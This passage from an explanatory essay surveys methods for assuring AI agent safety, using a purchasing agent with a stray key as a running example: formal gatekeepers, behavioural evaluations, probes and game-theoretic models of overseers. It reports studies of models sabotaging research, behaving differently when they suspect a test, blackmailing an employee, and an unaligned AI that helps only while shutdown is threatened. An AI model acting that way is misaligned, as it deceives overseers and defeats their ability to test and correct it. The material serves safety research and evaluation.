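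The comparison doesn't count harm that would have happened anyway, even if the AI could easily have prevented it. It also depends on what "doing nothing" means. This is fairly clear for an agent that buys computing power. But if an AI is already running a power grid, doing nothing could cause a blackout, and a lot of bad conduct would pass because it is less harmful than that. Comparing the AI with the grid's existing controller would probably be a better test.

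### Why write the assumptions down

Suppose an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. Concluding that the car fails less than once in a million miles assumes, even if nobody says so, that other drivers won't become more aggressive around such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that drivers may do so once they are used to the cars. A world model for the car would include a description of other drivers, which a regulator could read and reject.

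The central argument for this view is that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and an explicit model at least lets outsiders inspect those beliefs. Proponents add that if nobody can model the world well enough to show that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure by other means that it does.

The argument gives a good reason to prefer written assumptions to hidden ones, but it doesn't show that the written ones will be accurate. It also depends on people being able to understand the model. A trained simulator is a separate object that a regulator could ask for, but its assumptions may be as hard to find as those in training data.

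Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and they argue that if AI systems can do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing for models that humans can audit, because an AI system's internal model could be accurate but unreadable. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and readability in modelling people, and critics doubt that useful, sound models of complex settings are feasible at all.

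### Checking outputs without settling motives

Every output has to pass the verifier before it affects the world, so the approach doesn't require anyone to know what an AI system wants, how developers trained it, or how to interpret it. An agent inclined to use every key it found could still operate, provided the verifier stopped each harmful command. As with a filter, the guarantee would cover only the agent and verifier together.

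An alternative is to make the policy itself readable and prove things about it directly, but this could be harder. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They leave it as an empirical question whether the policy or a model of the world is easier to make readable in a given domain.

A gate protects only against effects that the world model represents. If the purchasing agent can write to colleagues, a model that covers only commands to the cloud provider will miss a message that persuades someone to raise the limit. The requirement to model every relevant effect rules out such a partial model, but it is hard to meet once an agent can talk to people.

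Since the world model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system while it runs. If observations contradicted the model, a simpler backup controller would take over. They would also let approval expire after a set time, which makes verification easier and gives errors less time to build up.

### ARIA's programme

The main attempt to build all this is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research. ARIA launched it in April 2024 with £59 million, as The Next Web reported in *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'* (2024).

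Dalrymple, its first director, planned what the thesis calls a "gatekeeper". AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of a system such as a power grid, and humans would audit every change. Developers would then train an AI controller for the grid, while other AI models searched for a proof that the controller met the specification. A trusted program would check the proof before the controller went into use. The programme would fund machine learning, applications, and tools for writing models and checking proofs. In the revised text of *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4.

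Dalrymple also hoped to change how rival AI developers behave. In the thesis, Dalrymple argues that they could rationally agree to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if two main conditions hold. This approach would have to make superhuman agents safe to release within 15 years and, until then, yield more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

In early 2025, ARIA offered software developers £14.2 million to build the tools, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025). That April, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) described nine teams working on applications. One application team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

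The plan changed in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the agency stopped its competition for a dedicated machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so many of the abilities the team would have developed seemed likely to arrive anyway.

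ARIA later cancelled its next call for applications in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical processes. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the applications were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat access, but that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper around a grid's own controller wouldn't stop an attacker who used another AI system against the grid.

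Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from machine learning to tools. It also states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The plan still includes specifications that compare harm with doing nothing.

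Cybersecurity comes first, partly because AI is making attacks easier and partly because formal proof has already worked there. In an American military research programme, HACMS, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Formal proof has scaled poorly to larger systems, but Ammann expects AI to change that. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a £20 million call for projects that run in eight-week sprints. ARIA is backing eight research projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027.

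Proofs about software also need a world model, but often a simpler one that describes the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Success with software would therefore be only weak evidence that people can build adequate models of hospitals or companies. ARIA's stated reasons for changing direction concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, so the change isn't evidence that such models can't be built. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

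The company with the purchasing agent could use verified account software to guarantee that an expired key never works, which would remove one way for the agent to exceed its limit.

### Where advocates would not use it

The original programme looked for problems that were "known in principle" and "predictable in principle". Dalrymple wanted areas where scientists broadly agree on how things work and can measure them, and where small differences at the start don't greatly change the result. The problems should be hard because they have many parts. Electricity grids and supply chains seemed to fit.

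Advocates of the approach don't propose it as a way to make chatbots safe, because they accept that natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. They also consider it less suitable when the outcome depends on what particular people do, unless there are enough people for their differences to average out. A grid operator can forecast a city's evening demand without knowing when any one household will boil a kettle. But if the purchasing agent asks an engineer to raise its limit, the company's bill may depend on how that one engineer answers.

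## The view that tendencies should be measured directly

Someone can test whether the purchasing agent would ask an engineer to raise its limit by putting the agent in a copy of the company's account, leaving a manager's key in the folder and watching what it does. Evaluators, who test AI models for developers and governments, mostly work this way. They build a situation, run the system in it many times and report how often it does what they are worried about. They don't need a formal model with an equation for the reviewer, and the method works on systems whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

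### Building the situation

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The scenarios varied in the aim of the research, the method, whether the research would change the model itself or a different one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. For example, the model might have to write training data to make a model with its own name less inclined to preserve itself. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the user and invented the results of any commands.

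Souly and colleagues tested four models from 2025 and found no sabotage. A grading model flagged some attempts, but people reviewed a subset of these and judged every one in it to be a false alarm. Two of the models often refused openly to help with the research. Souly and colleagues caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident of not being caught, or might wait for some other trigger.

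### What a clean record shows

Suppose an evaluator gives the purchasing agent n chances to use a key, and it never does. If it uses keys with probability p, independently each time, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 clean trials give a 95% upper bound of about 0.1%, and 300 only just rule out a rate of 1%. To reach one in ten thousand, an evaluator needs about 30,000 clean trials. A single failure in 3,000 raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

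The bound means that an agent with a rate above 0.1% would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that p is below 0.1% with probability 95%, which would also depend on what the evaluator had reason to think beforehand. Even a rate of 0.1% adds up over many opportunities.

The trials also have to be independent. An evaluator might get to 3,000 by running 30 situations 100 times each. If the agent nearly always does the same thing in a given situation, the repeats add little, and the evaluator has something closer to 30 trials and a bound near 10%. In the British tests, the model playing the user could also rewind a conversation and try another approach, which it often did after the tested model refused or mentioned a test. The resulting branches share a history, so they aren't independent.

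Most importantly, the bound covers only situations drawn the same way as the tests. An agent might use keys only after reading a message that nobody checks the account. If no test includes such a message, the agent will have a perfect record even after three million trials.

### Measuring how strong a tendency is

A failure rate depends on the mix of situations, so two evaluators can report different rates for the same agent. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, try to separate the tendency from the tests. They extend item response theory, a statistical method that test designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. In its usual form, someone with ability θ succeeds on a question of difficulty b with probability

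P = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1, and a determines how sharply success changes near b. More ability always helps. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. The purchasing agent has to seek computing eagerly enough to finish its jobs, but not so eagerly that it uses a stray key. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, with an "ideal band" between them:

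P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

They choose A so that success is certain in the middle of the band, and increase a for narrow bands so that the probability of success stays close to 0.5 at the limits. In one of their examples, a system chooses between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $101. Even a slight preference for red makes it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the band is wider, because only a strong preference for red would make the system choose wrongly.

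About 250 easy multiple-choice questions tested each of four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. A language model, GPT-4.1, followed written rubrics to place each question's limits on a scale from −3 to +3. Twelve models then answered the questions, both without special instructions and with instructions that pushed them to varying degrees towards one end of the scale. In most cases the correlation between the instructions and the measured tendency was at least 0.9, though for one model the correlation on extraversion was only 0.12. Without instructions, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk avoidance, which is strongly risk-seeking.

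These numbers are more useful if they predict behaviour on other tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right in six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exams. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (random guessing scores 0.5). Adding propensities to information about the abilities each question required raised AUROC by 0.019 on benchmarks the program hadn't trained on, a statistically significant but small gain. On benchmarks it had trained on, the gain was only 0.0015, which could be due to chance. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks, but leave testing this to future work.

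The method also requires someone to say where the ideal band lies. They can work this out by arithmetic for the pots of money, but for a stray key it depends on what the manager would have allowed.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, compares language models with people. The study turned statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I am quick to express an opinion", into 2,357 everyday dilemmas, each with two courses of action. The dilemmas concern empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 chose an action, and 25 language models each gave advice 20 times.

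Even when people were split about evenly, the models mostly gave the same advice more than 90% of the time, which makes repeated runs of one situation uninformative. When 80–90% of people agreed, even leading models favoured the opposite action in 15–20% of dilemmas. In one dilemma, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people would wait, but Grok 4 advised booking.

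Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked the models to rate themselves. All 25 put themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most leaned towards the impulsive option in dilemmas on which people disagreed. So asking the purchasing agent whether it would use a stray key is a poor substitute for leaving one in the folder and seeing what it does. The dilemmas share this weakness to a lesser degree, because the models advise a user and don't act themselves.

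### What "consistent" means

Both studies assume that a tendency is stable enough to measure. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define that stability without referring to anything inside the model. Inputs c come from a distribution d, and the model gives a response r with probability p(r | c). A measure m turns a collection of inputs and responses into a score, such as the percentage of truthful answers. A trait is a particular score s, and a model exhibits it consistently to the extent that the mean squared deviation

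E[(m − s)²]

is small. This equals the variance of the score plus the squared distance between its average and s. A model can therefore lack a trait because it is erratic or because it steadily does something else.

For the purchasing agent, let m be 1 when the agent leaves the limit alone and 0 when it raises the limit, and let the claimed trait be s = 1. Suppose one agent raises the limit at random on 1% of occasions. Another raises it whenever, and only when, a message says that nobody checks, which happens in 1% of inputs. Both have a deviation of 0.01. If every input starts to include the message, the random agent's deviation stays at 0.01 but the other's rises to 1. A claim that an agent is consistent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the distribution of inputs.

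A model's tendencies can also depend on the history of the conversation. Ward and colleagues found that truthfulness and harmfulness stayed steady over an interaction in some contexts, but in others mirrored the model's earlier behavior. An agent that has already bent several small rules may need different tests from one that has just started work.

### When the system may recognize a test

A test is informative only if the agent acts as it would in the same situation outside the test, and a mimic does not do this. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how much a few words about the situation can change a model's behaviour. They gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests, both in their original wording and with four kinds of added framing.

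On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. The change in compliance was statistically significant in 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing. Some shifts were large. For example, telling Qwen2-7B that the situation was hypothetical raised its compliance by 30.1 percentage points. Repeated runs of identical harmless prompts gave almost identical results, so noise in the set-up doesn't explain the shifts.

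Nayan and colleagues warn that test scores overstate how safely models behave in use. Their averages don't show this, because the models complied slightly less when told that the situation was real than when told about a grader. Perhaps both statements made the request seem more serious. Reporting a single compliance rate is still a problem, since one added sentence lowered the rate by more than a quarter. In a different task, *Value Leakage* (2026) found that a note describing the prompt as part of an evaluation reduced bias in almost all the models tested.

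Evaluators can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to code more often in settings that looked like tests. They then resampled parts of the main model's written reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The model still used type hints 7.0% more in test-like settings, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3%. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to behave this way, the experiment can't show how common the behaviour is, but it does show that evaluators who read a model's reasoning can miss it.

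More realistic tests help up to a point. Souly and colleagues imitated the tools and instructions of a real coding product, and models could barely distinguish tests on ordinary coding tasks from real use. When asked, they could still recognize the sabotage scenarios as tests. Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned first. A preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it reasoned first. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly attributes such suspicion to how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario looks.

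Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of suspicion doesn't make a test less valid if the same task would also cause it in real use. For example, the purchasing agent might mistake a real stray key for a trap. But this holds only if the tests and real use contain the same mix of tasks, and an evaluator looking for rare opportunities deliberately changes that mix.

### The comparison with ape language

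*Lessons from a Chimp*, also written at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and stories like this convinced many researchers that apes could use language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of a chimp called Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting them.

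*Lessons from a Chimp* finds similar faults in studies of scheming, including relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Some studies treat any departure from perfect behaviour as a sign of scheming, but a model that chooses words partly at random will sometimes err without any bad tendency. One study of models that cheat at chess counted some merely unexpected moves as "hacks". In an experiment where a model blackmails an employee, the scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. The experiment shows that the model can produce blackmail, but not how often it would in a less contrived setting.

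One remedy is to keep the structure of a test and change the story. Suppose a model wavers when told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. If it wavers just as much when told to recommend one dessert and that another is better, the cause may be the conflicting instructions rather than a wish to survive.

These criticisms apply equally to reassuring results. If a contrived scenario is weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves in use, it is still weak evidence when the model behaves well in it. The study by Nayan and colleagues avoids one of these faults by comparing the same requests under different framings. Calling the result "awareness" is more doubtful, since a model can respond differently to a sentence about grading without having any view about whether it is being graded.

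The cause of a change in a model's behaviour affects what an evaluator should expect in other situations. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that a tendency to please researchers, rather than scheming, can make models suspect a test and then act as if they were faking good behaviour. A sycophantic model might behave better when nobody seems to be studying it, whereas a scheming model might behave worse.

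### Looking inside the network

Some researchers hope to resolve such ambiguities by examining the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the activations of six open models on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations gave a direction that they used as a "probe" to score other prompts. At its best layer, the probe separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model.

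A judging model found no sign that the models suspected a test in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to produce a response that mentioned a test, with correlations below 0.19. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed activations along the probe's direction in four of the models, the responses mentioned tests more often.

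One explanation is that the models represent something they don't express. Another is that the probe partly detects style, because benchmark questions look different from users' messages. Nayan and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. When they varied the format and purpose of prompts separately, several models that had seemed able to recognize tests performed at about chance.

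Researchers can also use internal evidence to change a model's behaviour. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write type hints in tests, then altered its activations so that it behaved in tests as it did in deployment. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a similar intervention on Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. This is a reason to doubt that good behaviour in tests will carry over to deployment, although suppressing a feature may disrupt other things the model uses it for.

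Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal evidence can't identify a model's beliefs, desires or intentions without evidence of how it behaves across many contexts. Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. Someone who accepts a claim acts on it for some purpose but may not think it's true. Both states can guide action across many subjects, so a probe could easily fail to distinguish them. To tell them apart, we have to vary both the evidence and the practical stakes, because beliefs respond to evidence and acceptances vary with the stakes.

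If a probe finds that the purchasing agent represents "nobody checks this account" as true, the agent may believe it, or may only be accepting a message that says so for the current task. An evaluator could make a mistake more serious and see whether the agent still relies on the message. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation.

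Philosophers who are more optimistic about internal evidence reply that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to their internals. But having access to the internals doesn't mean we understand them, and even in the steering experiments, researchers rely on behaviour to show that the intervention worked. Hua and colleagues could confirm that they had recovered the model's deployment behaviour because they had a record of it. An evaluator looking for a tendency that has never appeared has no such record. Behaviour alone can't easily expose a mimic, however, so the two kinds of evidence are more useful together. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internals has value, and object only to treating it as the largest part of the answer.

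Friedman and Duede recommend "severe" tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. By this standard, 3,000 trials without a failure severely test the claim that an agent fails less than 0.1% of the time in those kinds of situations. But the same trials don't severely test the claim that "it would not seize resources if given the chance", because an agent that would do so only under untested conditions would pass every trial. Friedman and Duede concede that good conduct in one context may not carry over to another, and they consider it a strength of their approach that it builds up limited conclusions slowly.

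### Choosing the situations

Evaluators need a view about which features of the world matter, even though they don't need a formal world model. The British scenarios vary four factors but not many others, such as the time of day and the tone of the user's messages. This is reasonable only if the omitted factors have little effect on sabotage. A causal modeller makes the same kind of judgement when choosing variables, and either the modeller or the evaluator could leave out the message that nobody checks the account.

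Some tests also contain their own world model. When Sonnet 4.5 generates a made-up output for a command, it acts as a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read, which is level 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. If it simulates a reviewer who is more alert than real reviewers, the tested model's good behaviour may not continue outside the test.

An evaluator can do without the simulator by testing the purchasing agent in the company's real account, with the provider's real software and real engineers answering its messages. Someone still has to decide which folder gets the key, what messages arrive that day and who is on duty. Drawing these details at random from the company's records would leave fewer decisions to make, but stray keys are rare in the records and the worst combinations have never occurred. An evaluator who adds such cases by hand has to imagine how they would arise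 and which details the agent would respond to.

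## How other agents' responses change the claim

An evaluator who tests the purchasing agent in its first month probably meets alert reviewers, because people watch a new system closely. In the causal model they catch 90% of the agent's changes to the spending limit. Suppose that after a quiet year they only skim the log, and catch 50%. If a key is in reach, the agent still raises the limit with probability 0.01, but the probability that it ends the day with too much computing is now

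P(R | do(C = 1)) = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

The figure was 0.001 before, and nobody has changed the agent. The action claim is still as true as before, but the outcome claim is now five times riskier, possibly because of the agent's own good record.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' example, other drivers become increasingly aggressive, and a self-driving car's accident rate can go up even though its software stays the same. So anyone who makes an outcome claim has to account for how other people and programs will respond. They can predict the responses from records, allow for a range of them, or work out what the others would choose.

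### Behaviour learned from records

The easiest approach is to assign fixed probabilities to other people's responses. The company counts how often reviewers caught a change last year and puts that figure in the model. This works if the reviewers behave the same way whatever the agent does.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who work at the driving-technology company Mobileye, explain why a simulator's accuracy for one driving policy doesn't carry over to another. Suppose a simulator of human drivers predicts the accident rate of one policy almost perfectly. The developers then change the policy, and with probability 10⁻⁸ the new one does something odd that confuses the people nearby and leads to a crash. The simulator may not include that reaction, since nobody had seen it when the developers tested the simulator against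 reality.

An update could do the same to the purchasing agent. If the new version attaches a long, polite justification to every change, reviewers who caught 90% of the bare changes may approve these. The company could collect fresh records after each update, but this isn't feasible for rare accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want fewer than one fatality per billion hours of driving. They estimate that testing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

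Records are still a good guide when other people can't tell which version of a system they are dealing with, or don't care.

### A set of allowed behaviours

A checker can list everything the reviewer might do and require the claim to hold in every case, rather than predict what the reviewer will do. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people in a world model this way. If the reviewer may catch anywhere from 50% to 90% of changes, the worst case for the purchasing agent is 0.005, and that bound still holds if reviewers become less careful, as long as their catch rate stays within that range.

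Mobileye's rules for self-driving cars, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, require that a car never cause an accident, given reasonable assumptions about everyone else. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't promise that the car will never be in an accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy highway, with others on every side, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it.

For a car following another in the same lane, the assumption is that the car in front never brakes harder than some value a_front. The rear car may take a time ρ to respond, and at worst it speeds up at a rate a_accel during that time. It must then brake at a rate of at least a_brake. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe gap is

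d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_brake) − v_f² / (2 a_front)

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response takes 1 second, the rear car speeds up at 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Then

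d = 30 + 1 + 32²/8 − 30²/16 = 159 − 56.25 = 102.75 m

If the front car may brake at 10 m/s², the last term shrinks to 45 m and the gap has to be 114 m. If the rear car kept a gap of exactly 102.75 m and the front car braked at 10 m/s², the rear car could, in the worst case, hit it at about 9.5 m/s. The shorter gap would have been calculated correctly from a false assumption about the front car's braking.

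If we assume the worst and put no limit on the front car's braking, the gap becomes 159 m, as if every car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic couldn't flow normally at that distance. They want regulators to choose the values, so that a public authority decides which behaviour by other drivers a car has to be ready for.

The rules also have to be compatible when there are many other agents. Under Mobileye's definitions, a car can work out the proper response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a small change would make this impossible. If cars also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, a car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction or towards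 each other.

A set of allowed behaviours may leave out a response that the system's own caution provokes. For example, if the system leaves a gap of 114 m, another driver may pull into it.

### Agents who choose their responses

Reviewers relax for a reason. Checking takes effort, and it seems pointless if the agent never misbehaves. A game-theoretic model includes such reasons.

In an invented example, a check always catches a misused key. The reviewer loses 1 by checking and 20 by missing a misuse. The agent gains 1 from misusing a key if nobody checks and loses 9 if somebody does. If the agent never misused keys, the reviewer would stop checking, and if the reviewer never checked, the agent would always misuse them. The only stable arrangement is for both to act partly at random. The agent misuses the key 5% of the time, so the reviewer expects to lose 1 whether or not they check (0.05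 × 20 = 1). The reviewer checks 10% of the time, so the agent's expected gain from misuse equals its expected loss (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9). This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

Now the company raises the agent's penalty from 9 to 19. A model that holds the reviewer's behavior fixed predicts that the agent will stop using keys. But in the new equilibrium the reviewer checks only 5% of the time and the agent uses keys exactly as often as before, so slightly more misuse gets through. These numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because a real language model may not weigh gains and losses like this and real reviewers take time to adjust. Still, the company could not have learned from a table of last year's catches that a heavier penalty could fail.

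Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) combine such games with causal models in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. In a causal game, some variables are decisions, which have no probabilities until the agents choose their policies, and others are utilities, which score the result for each agent. Other variables represent the policies. A "rationality relation" describes how each agent picks its policy given the others' policies and the rest of the game. The agent may pick the best response, or just one that is good enough. A game can have several equilibria, so the answer to a causal question may be a set of values rather than a single number.

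An intervention's effect also depends on whether the other agents learn of it before they choose their policies. Hammond and colleagues describe a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and who may go to university before applying for a job. The firm's hiring system sees only the worker's education. Getting the job raises the worker's payoff by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

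Suppose someone forces the worker to go to university and the firm doesn't know, so it keeps its existing policy. In one equilibrium no worker goes to university, so the firm's policy towards graduates never applies and could be anything, including rejecting them all. The worker's expected payoff could then be as low as −1.5. In other equilibria the firm hires graduates and the payoff is 3.5. If the firm knew that every worker had been sent, it could learn nothing from a degree and would do best to hire everyone. The payoff would then be 3.5 for certain. Hammond and colleagues' own example of an announced intervention is a lottery that sends half of all workers to university. The firm again hires everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25.

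For the purchasing agent, the intervention is a key that the security team leaves in the folder. If the team tells the reviewers first, they will probably check every change that day, and the test will provide little evidence about ordinary days. If it tells nobody, the reviewers will behave as usual. The reviewers may also know about the intervention when the agent doesn't, or the agent may have read a message that the reviewers haven't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to such cases by letting each agent base its decisions only on the interventions it can see. A claim about what happens "if given the chance" should therefore specify who knows about the chance.

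So far the relaxed reviewer has changed only the outcome. If the agent anticipates how the reviewer will respond, its action can change too. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes an AI that is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or unaligned. An unaligned AI loses 1 by helping humans and gains 1 by not helping. Either kind gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if its human overseer shuts it down. The overseer can't see which kind it is, and shuts down any AI that doesn't help. An unaligned AI therefore helps, because it scores 9 by helping and −9 by not helping.

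If the overseer stopped shutting AIs down, helping would still score 9 but not helping would score 11. An unaligned AI that knew this would stop helping. A test would have accurately recorded its earlier good conduct, but that conduct depended on what the overseer would have done if the AI had not helped.

Strategic models can predict responses that appear in no record, which is a big advantage when a system is new. But using them requires knowing what everyone wants. In the invented game, the agent uses keys twice as often if the reviewer loses 10 instead of 20 by missing a misuse, and few companies could say which number is right.

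### What an agent can bring about

"Given the chance" is about what the agent could do, and "would not" is about what it would choose. Computer scientists have a language for the first part, called alternating-time temporal logic. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ means that the group C has a joint strategy that makes γ true whatever everyone else does. In an example from Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*,

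⟨⟨taxi⟩⟩ G ¬fatality

means that an autonomous taxi can drive in such a way that nobody ever gets killed. (G means "always", and F means "at some point".) The logic can also be connected to causal models. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, show how to turn a structural causal model into a game in which each move is an intervention on an agent's variable.

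The taxi formula can be true of a taxi that speeds through every red light, because it requires only that a safe way of driving exist. To find out whether the taxi will drive safely, a checker has to replace the taxi's free choice with its actual policy.

For the purchasing agent, the obvious formula is ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ F R, which means that the agent can end up with too much computing whatever the others do. This is false if the reviewer can always reverse a change in time. But the company could still end up with too much computing, because a reviewer who can reverse every change may miss half of them. The company has nothing to worry about if the agent, the reviewer, the provider and everyone else couldn't bring about R even by working together. People say there is "a chance" of R in cases between a guarantee and an impossibility, where the agent could get the computing if the others did what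 they might well do.

Asking what the defenders can do may be more useful. The formula ⟨⟨reviewer, provider⟩⟩ G ¬R means that the reviewer and the provider can together keep the agent within its allowance, however it behaves. If this is false, no amount of diligence can guarantee the company's safety. If it is true, the company still has to make sure that the reviewer and the provider do what is needed to keep the agent within its allowance.

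Lack of information limits ability too. Suppose a manager's key is in one of ten locked folders, and one wrong attempt locks the account for good. Some move would get the key wherever it is, but an agent that can't tell the ten cases apart has no strategy that works in all of them. In the version of the logic that Mikulski and colleagues use, the agent therefore doesn't have the ability to get the key. A colleague who tells it the right folder gives it that ability. The logic can also express this by putting one ability inside another, as in "the colleague can bring it about that the agent can get the key."

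### Proving abilities one part at a time

Checking such formulas is hard because the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and the number of strategies grows even faster. No algorithm can settle every case for groups of agents that have incomplete information and remember everything they have seen.

Mikulski and colleagues get around some of this with an assume–guarantee scheme. To show that a group can achieve a goal together, they split the goal into one part for each member. Then they:

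1. replace everything around each member with a simpler environment that allows at least as much as the real one;
2. show that the member has a strategy for its own part in that simpler environment;
3. check that the agents near it, meaning those connected to it within a chosen number of steps, really do behave in ways the simpler environment allows.

If every member passes, the group can achieve the whole goal. As with a sound over-approximation, a strategy that succeeds when the surroundings can do more also succeeds when they can do less.

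Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, tested an early version of assume-guarantee verification on a model of voters and a coercer who may punish them. To check what one voter could achieve, they used a simplified coercer who waits for that voter's report and may treat the other voters in any way. With five voters, the full model had 6.43 million states, and the search timed out after two hours. The simplified model had about 55,000 states, and the search took less than a tenth of a second.

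But the scheme can miss abilities that exist. In the 2023 paper, two trains share a tunnel, and a controller sets the signal. The trains can cooperate so that each gets through repeatedly. Neither can guarantee this alone, because the other might stop in the wrong place and leave the signal stuck, so the member-by-member proof fails. A second rule, which lets the checker treat several agents as one unit, can prove any such ability if the unit is large enough. But when the unit is the whole group, the rule saves little or no work.

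A proof that the reviewer and the provider can contain the agent is worth having. But failing to prove that the agent and a careless colleague can get extra computing power is not evidence that they can't.

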